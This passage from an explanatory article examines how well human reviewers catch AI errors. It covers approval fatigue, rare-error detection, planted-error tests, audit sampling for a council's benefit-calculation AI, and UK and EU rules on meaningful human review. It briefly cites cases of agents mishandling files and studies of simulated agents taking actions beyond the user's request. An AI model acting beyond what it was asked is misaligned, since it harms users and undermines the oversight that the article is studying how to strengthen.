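The setting may have made the testers more or less careful than usual. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. A command to delete files is less alarming when nobody owns the files, and someone paid to complete a session may just want to finish. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not which behaviour mattered. It is also unclear how closely they resembled Claude Code's users. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while its chart caption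 calls them paid developers.

The decline over time is harder to interpret than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people before and after 50 prompts. Anthropic says the command appeared "partway through each session" but doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position at random. If it wasn't random, the testers who saw the command late could be mostly those who clicked through prompts quickly, and they might have missed it early on too. The article also doesn't give the size of each group. If 200 testers saw the command after 50 or more prompts, 5% would be ten people, with an interval from about 3% to 9%.

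The article doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands either, so nobody can calculate their d-prime, which measures how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. The table shows two possibilities.

| | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.9 |
| Later, if refusals of harmless commands stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.2 |
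| Later, if refusals of harmless commands also fall | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 |

If the testers still refused 3% of harmless commands, they had almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If that rate fell to 0.5%, they could tell them apart as well as before and had only become more inclined to approve any command.

Such a shift could come from experience rather than tiredness, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. An experiment could separate the two causes by giving some testers a break after 50 prompts. Rest should restore tired testers' attention, but it wouldn't change what they had learned about how rare dangerous commands are.

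The study supports a change to Anthropic's own product, so an independent repeat would be useful, with random placement and a count of refused harmless commands. But the company's interest doesn't make the main result implausible. Even if the setting had halved people's attention, they would have caught only about 27% with their usual attention.

### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly with visual searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes simulated baggage screening by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. It matters in medicine because breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired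 basic research in medical image perception*.

People miss rare targets partly because they give up sooner when they rarely find anything. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target. In easy searches, some press the usual "no target" button too quickly, and letting them correct their answer removes many of these misses. This doesn't help in difficult searches, according to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Attention also drifts, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to this, after comparing searches in which targets appeared 10% and 50% of the time among 60 people.

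A calculation with signal detection theory shows why rarity alone can lower the catch rate. Take a reviewer with a d-prime of 2 who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, counting a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. If half of the outputs are wrong, the best threshold lies midway between the curves for right and wrong outputs, and the reviewer catches 84% of errors. If errors become rarer, the threshold has to move by

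ln(number of right outputs ÷ number of wrong outputs) ÷ d′

When 2% of outputs are wrong, there are 49 right ones for every wrong one. The threshold therefore moves by 1.95 standard deviations, and the catch rate falls to 17%, even though the reviewer is as alert and skilled as before. At the old threshold, they would have rejected 16% of right outputs, which would be far too many when almost all outputs are right.

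This policy is reasonable only if missing an error is no worse than a needless rejection. If a missed error does 49 times as much harm, the best threshold is midway again, and the reviewer should still catch 84% of errors. People who review dangerous but rare commands should therefore tolerate many false alarms, but the experiments suggest that they come to tolerate fewer.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem, because rarity affects them all in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students knew that 10% of the images showed one, and on average they missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because most individual votes on those images were wrong. Other experiments in which two people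 searched have produced mixed results.

Most of this evidence comes from studies using pictures, letters and X-rays. A reviewer reading an AI-written contract has different skills and more context, so the effect may be larger or smaller.

### How planted errors change the catch rate

Seeding makes errors more common, which can lead reviewers to catch a larger share of them. Suppose the reviewer with a d-prime of 2 checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the company adds 30 seeded errors. Now 50 of 1,030 outputs are wrong, or 4.9%. If the reviewer adjusts fully to the new rate, the catch rate rises from 17% to 31%. The company would measure 31% and overestimate the share of errors its staff catch when it isn't testing them.

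Becker and colleagues observed this kind of change in the laboratory. They had 32 students search for the letters T and O among similar shapes. In one part of the experiment, they mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target, and after each one they told the students where it was. Detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% without the extra trials to 75.6% with them, and false alarms didn't change significantly. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback.

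However, when all the extra targets in another experiment were one letter, students became no better at finding the other letter they were looking for. Similarly, if an insurer planted only wrong payment amounts, its staff might get better at catching those but no better at catching missed policy exclusions. The catch rate measured on planted errors would then rise more than the catch rate for real ones.

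People can also find more targets by reporting targets more often. Chen and Howe tested a possible alternative to having two people read each breast scan. Participants searched images alone. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and extra targets raised the overall share to 44%. The participants knew why the extra targets were there. They made more correct detections and more false alarms than under a double-reading procedure, with no convincing evidence that they were better at telling targets from non-targets. Only 13 people searched under both procedures, so the experiments could have missed a modest improvement.

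Epping and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In all groups, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. These were mixed with practice images that had known answers, on which people got feedback. The researchers varied how many of the practice images showed cancerous cells, and whether people answered yes or no or estimated a probability. With either kind of answer, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms when half of the practice images showed such cells than when 20% did.

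An organisation that wants to measure everyday performance should therefore plant few errors and spread them over many outputs. It can also audit a random sample of outputs from weeks with no planted errors, to see whether staff caught real errors about as often as planted errors of the same kinds. If the main aim is to keep people alert, more planted errors may be worthwhile, but the catch rate then measures how staff perform when alert rather than day to day.

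### Remedies that also serve as tests

If people catch more errors after a change that makes them think, they could probably have caught more all along. Cognitive forcing relies on this idea and uses small obstacles to slow quick decisions, such as a checklist or a timer that delays the answer. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried such obstacles with about 200 people. When the simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, the obstacles led to better decisions than explanations did.

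People disliked them, though, and those who already enjoy thinking problems through benefited most. A ten-second delay on each of 200 approvals a day also adds up to about 33 minutes. The delay may not help if people just wait for it to end, and Chen and Howe note that making people search for longer had not reduced misses in difficult searches.

An organisation can use cognitive forcing as a test by applying it to a random half of outputs and comparing how often reviewers catch seeded errors in each half. The obstacle should come before both approving and rejecting, because a checklist that appears only before approval makes rejecting easier, and people may then object more without thinking more. If the catch rate doesn't change, the reviewers may lack the knowledge they need. For example, most participants in *Bias in the Loop* failed to apply the emissions rules, and reviewers wouldn't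 learn those rules by being made to wait.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking people for their reasons before they approve an important action. Reviewers might have to state which assumption the approval rests on, or what evidence would change their mind. Someone who hasn't examined a payment will struggle to give a specific reason, such as that it matches the invoice. But the answers take time to write, and people can learn to give stock ones, much as physicians select "will monitor" when they override a drug warning. Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment on whether these questions improve decisions, so an organisation would have to test this by asking them on random occasions and comparing how many seeded errors people catch with and without them.

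Another option is to ask people less often. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings in chatbots, recommends focusing warnings on the most serious risks, because people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. An agent could also finish a coherent piece of work and present all the changes at once, so the reviewer can see how they fit together. But each approval would then cover more changes, so a careless one would do more damage.

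Too many approval requests can lead people to stop reviewing altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These reports don't show how often the same choice caused no trouble. Still, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which an "always allow" option reduces fatigue but widens what an agent can do without review.

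Cutting the number of approval requests doesn't guarantee closer attention to the rest. Yan compared people who were asked to approve each action of a simulated agent with people who first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or make the agent ask. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules stopped a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the user's request, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

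Most participants had put off the decision by choosing "ask", which they did for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved many of the actions when the agent asked. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically. If fatigue had been the main reason for approving such actions, fewer prompts should have helped. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the two groups' procedures differed in more than the number of prompts. The experiment is better evidence against relying on fewer requests alone than against fatigue as a cause of approvals in long sessions.

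Breaks are a more direct test of fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, switching between tasks, and splitting long supervision periods among several people. These all take staff time, and someone who takes over halfway through has to learn what the agent has already done. If an organisation schedules breaks at random and the catch rate for seeded errors recovers after them, fatigue was probably lowering it. If rest makes no difference but people catch a larger share of errors when errors become more common, they had probably stopped expecting to find any.

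## Reading the indicators together in everyday use

Organisations use breaks and planted errors as tests only occasionally. The rest of the time, they rely on their logs and whatever checks they can manage, because nobody knows the right answer for most outputs.

Suppose a British council uses an AI system to calculate how much housing support each applicant should get. Caseworkers see the application and the proposed amount. In three months they accept 9,500 of 10,000 proposed amounts unchanged and edit or override the other 500. An experienced caseworker needs half an hour to work out an amount independently, so checking all 10,000 this way would take 5,000 hours.

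### What to log

| Field | What the council records | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, instructions and benefit rules in force | Comparing behaviour before and after a change |
| Risk class | Size of the payment and whether income is irregular, set before the review | Auditing more where errors are likely or expensive |
| Time | When the caseworker opened the output and decided, and how many came before it that day | Ruling out a full reading, and looking for fatigue |
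| Checks made | Documents opened, recalculations, calls to the applicant | Seeing whether checks follow risk |
| Edits | The AI's amount, the final amount and the reason for the change | Separating corrections from preferences |
| Final decision | Accepted unchanged, changed, rejected or passed to a colleague | Dividing the outputs for the audit |
| Later outcome | Appeals, repayments, corrections and audit results | Finding errors that nobody noticed at the time |

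In *Human review*, its guide to auditing AI, the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator) asks organisations to log every override and the reason for it. A log of overrides alone would leave out the 9,500 accepted outputs, which contain the errors that reviewers missed.

Later outcomes can take time to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring them immediately for factual tasks, but days or weeks later for advice and planning. People are also more likely to report some errors than others. An applicant who gets £40 too little may appeal, while one who gets £40 too much will probably say nothing. If the council counted only appeals, it would miss most overpayments, so it also needs a random audit.

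### Drawing the audit samples

A simple random sample of 300 outputs would include only about 15 that caseworkers had changed. The council therefore samples the two groups separately:

1. It waits until the three months are over, so that nobody knows in advance which outputs it will audit.
2. Software picks 200 accepted and 100 changed outputs at random.
3. Auditors work out each amount from the application before they see the AI's figure or the caseworker's.
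4. They compare their result with both figures, because a caseworker may have replaced one wrong amount with another.

| | Accepted unchanged | Changed or overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| AI's amount wrong, in the audit | 8 (4%) | 60 (60%) | 68 |
| AI's amount wrong, estimated for all | 380 | 300 | 680 |

Caseworkers caught about 300 errors and missed about 380, so the AI's accuracy is about 93% and the catch rate is 300 ÷ 680, or 44%. The 95% acceptance rate did not show either figure.

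Each audited output has to count for the number of outputs it represents, which is 47.5 for an accepted output and five for a changed one. Adding the two samples together without these weights would give a catch rate of 88%, because caseworkers changed 60 of the 68 wrong outputs in them.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only eight errors in 200 accepted outputs. The true error rate among accepted outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0% to 7.7% (a 95% confidence interval), which means between 194 and 731 missed errors and a catch rate between 29% and 61%. Uncertainty about the changed outputs widens the catch rate's range by only about a percentage point, so any extra audits should go mainly to accepted outputs. If the council audited 800 of them and again found 4% wrong, the range would narrow to between 36% and 53%, but this would take another 300 hours. The council could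 also combine results from several quarters, provided the system and the work stayed much the same.

Rare but serious cases need their own sample. If 1,000 of the accepted outputs involved large payments, a random sample of 200 would include about 21 of them. Even if all 21 were right, the error rate for large payments could be as high as 13%. The council could instead audit 100 large and 100 ordinary payments, and weight the results by each group's share of accepted outputs.

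About 200 of the changed outputs were right before a caseworker changed them, so the review may also have introduced new mistakes. If none of those 200 changes did harm and all the corrections of wrong outputs were good, 96.2% of the final amounts are right. If the corrections were good but all 200 changes made a right amount wrong, the figure is 94.2%, only one percentage point better than the AI alone.

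### Joint patterns

Combinations of these figures can narrow down the explanation.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High acceptance, short review time, low catch rate | People approve without looking, or no longer expect errors | Plant errors early and late in sessions, and schedule breaks at random |
| High acceptance, short review time, high catch rate | The system is good and people know where it fails | See whether the catch rate holds after the next update |
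| High acceptance, long review time, low catch rate | People look but lack the knowledge, or the output persuades them | Ask for their own answer first, and give a random half better reference material |
| High acceptance, with checks concentrated on risky cases | Selective checking, as justified trust requires | Audit some unchecked low-risk cases |
| Acceptance rising while the AI's accuracy stays level | Habit, fatigue or pressure to accept | Compare catch rates for the two periods |
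| Many changes, mostly to right outputs | Distrust or personal preference | Sort the changes by reason, and show staff the system's record |
| Many changes, mostly to wrong outputs | A weak system and attentive staff | Compare the total time with doing the work by hand |

If caseworkers spend a median of 50 seconds on an output whether or not the applicant's income is regular, the council seems closest to the first row. But changing 500 outputs at random would have caught only about 34 errors, and these caseworkers caught about 300. Even at the bottom of its range, their catch rate is far above the 5% that random changes would produce. They are clearly noticing some of the errors, though they still miss more than half.

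It may be reasonable for caseworkers not to recalculate every output they accept. If each recalculation takes half an hour of a caseworker's time, costing £15, and one accepted output in 25 is wrong, recalculating them all would cost £375 for each error found. That is too much if a typical error is a few pounds.

The assessment changes if the errors are concentrated in one type of application. Suppose 20 of the 200 audited outputs involved irregular income, and five of the eight errors were among them. A quarter of those 20 were wrong, so finding an error in this group would cost about £60. With so few cases, the true error rate could be as low as 11%, but even then the cost would be only about £135. Caseworkers who give these applications the same 50 seconds as the others are trusting the AI too much on them, even if their trust is justified for the other 180. The council should confirm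 the pattern in a new sample, since anyone who searches eight errors for a common feature will probably find one.

### Asking for the user's own answer first

To estimate how many acceptances are cases where the caseworker would have chosen the same amount anyway, the council could have the software pick 200 applications at random and hide the AI's amount until the caseworker has entered one.

Suppose the caseworker's amount and the AI's amount match in 170 of these 200 cases. In the other 30, caseworkers switch to the AI's amount 12 times and keep their own 18 times. The final acceptance rate is 91%, but in 170 of the 182 acceptances the caseworker had already reached the same amount. Auditors can concentrate on the 30 disagreements to see whether caseworkers switched in the right cases, and check a few of the 170 matches for shared mistakes.

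The drop from 95% to 91% also suggests that caseworkers accept some amounts they would have questioned if they had done the sum themselves, although with 200 cases the gap is only just larger than chance would explain. People who answer first may stick to their answer, so these cases don't show exactly how caseworkers behave on an ordinary day. At up to half an hour each, 200 such cases could take 100 hours.

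*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used the same order in an experiment with doctors, who diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and laypeople, who answered science questions. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's answer, gave a final answer, learned which was right and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The experiment did not assign trust at random, so something else, such as a run of difficult cases, may explain part of the difference.

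The ratings were hard to replace with log data. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating a person's trust from earlier interactions, such as using the AI's accuracy in the last five. The best correlated at 0.51 with people's own ratings. None scored above 0.5 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of high-trust or low-trust moments that a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. These methods also had the right answer after every problem, whereas the council has it for 3% of its outputs. The council would probably learn more about attitudes from a short question about trust after an occasional case than from its whole log.

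Asking people how much they trust the AI can also show when help is useful. In one experiment, laypeople worked with a small language model that gave reasons against its own answer when their trust was above 8, and reasons for it when their trust was below 5. At high trust, people switched to wrong answers 42.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% without this help. At low trust, they resisted right answers 44.4% of the time, compared with 65.1% without it. Each group had only 30 people, and the question came after every problem, which would soon annoy caseworkers.

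### Comparing behaviour before and after a model change

An update gives the council a chance to test whether trust in the AI is justified. It can first run the new version on the 300 audited applications, for which it already knows the correct amounts, and weight the results as before.

Suppose the AI's error rate rises from 6.8% to 10%. If caseworkers keep accepting 97.9% of right outputs and 55.9% of wrong ones, the acceptance rate will fall from 95% to 93.7%. Between two batches of 10,000 outputs, a fall of 1.3 percentage points is too large to be chance, though it looks trivial on a dashboard. If acceptance stays at 95%, caseworkers have become more lenient or the new errors are harder to spot.

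The audit would take longer than the acceptance rate to reveal a change. The council would need to audit roughly 1,860 accepted outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the expected rise in errors among them, from 4% to about 6%. However, only an audit can show why the acceptance rate changed.

Other things may change in the same month, such as the benefit rules or the kind of people who apply. If tests on old cases suggest that the new version is no worse, the council can use it on a random half of applications for a few weeks and compare the halves. Caseworkers who know about the update have good reason to check more for a while, because they have less evidence about the new version than about the old one. If the log of checks shows no increase, their trust probably has little to do with the system's record.

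### What auditing costs, and how it goes wrong

The 300 audits take 150 hours, and the auditors can be wrong too. When errors are rare, even a small share of false alarms distorts the result badly. If the auditors never missed an error but wrongly rejected 2% of correct amounts, about four of the eight errors in the accepted sample would be false alarms. Correcting for these would lower the estimate of missed errors from 380 to 194 and raise the catch rate from 44% to 60%.

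A second auditor should therefore recheck all 68 supposed errors and some outputs that passed, without knowing the first auditor's answers. Where the two disagree, they may have found an ambiguous rule instead of a mistake.

Audit results are weak evidence about individual employees. If 20 caseworkers each handled 500 outputs, the 200 audited acceptances come to about ten per person. A caseworker of average skill has a one in three chance of at least one missed error among those ten, so about seven of the 20 would look careless through bad luck. The council should report results for the whole team and restrict access to individual records. It needs to keep the names in those records because the ICO asks organisations to be able to review decisions again if a reviewer turns out to have acted improperly.

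Since detailed logs are also a form of surveillance, staff should know what the council records, why, and who can see it. Using the records to manage people also brings legal risks. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives an example of an automated decision with significant effects: a factory worker's pay for each shift depends on a program's predictions of productivity, with no meaningful human review. A council that let software set caseworkers' pay from their review times could be making the same kind of decision. In another example, there is meaningful human involvement because an HR manager reviews attendance data before warning an employee for lateness.

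Caseworkers who feel watched may also change their behaviour to suit the measure. They can leave an application open while making tea, open a document without reading it, or change a word so the output doesn't count as accepted unchanged. The audit can also discourage good work. The council checks one in five changed outputs but only about one in 48 accepted ones, so a caseworker who changes an amount is nearly ten times as likely to face an audit. If audits can lead to blame, accepting the output is safer for the caseworker. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quoted the regulator's advice that reviewers should feel confident they won't be penalised for overriding the AI.

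The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. This is similar to planting errors and harder to game than a timer, because reviewers have to find something wrong.

### What the law expects of human review

Under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, a decision without meaningful human involvement is "solely automated", even if a person clicked a button. If the decision also has legal or similarly significant effects, as one on housing support does, the organisation must provide safeguards. The present provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

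Under the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, reviewers should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. They must review every decision about a person before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The council can therefore use its audit to check how well caseworkers review decisions, but not as a substitute for their reviews.

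This is stricter than the rule that a check should be worth the effort. A caseworker who approves low-risk applications without properly reviewing them may be using their time sensibly, yet those decisions could count as solely automated. The ICO found this pattern in recruitment. A case study in its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who looks properly at candidates the software marks green but only glances at those it marks red before rejecting them. Those rejections count as solely automated. An audit should therefore compare how people treat each kind of recommendation, since an average over all candidates would hide the difference. Employers can either review every candidate meaningfully or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

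The guidance on AI and automated decisions isn't final, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in mid-November. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code of practice on AI is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

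*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

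The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

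Being aware of automation bias doesn't stop people from missing errors, but neither Article 14 nor the UK draft guidance sets a minimum catch rate. In its audit guide, the regulator asks organisations to document their own sampling method, accuracy targets and tolerances. The council would therefore have to decide how many missed errors it can accept, preferably before it sees the 44% figure.
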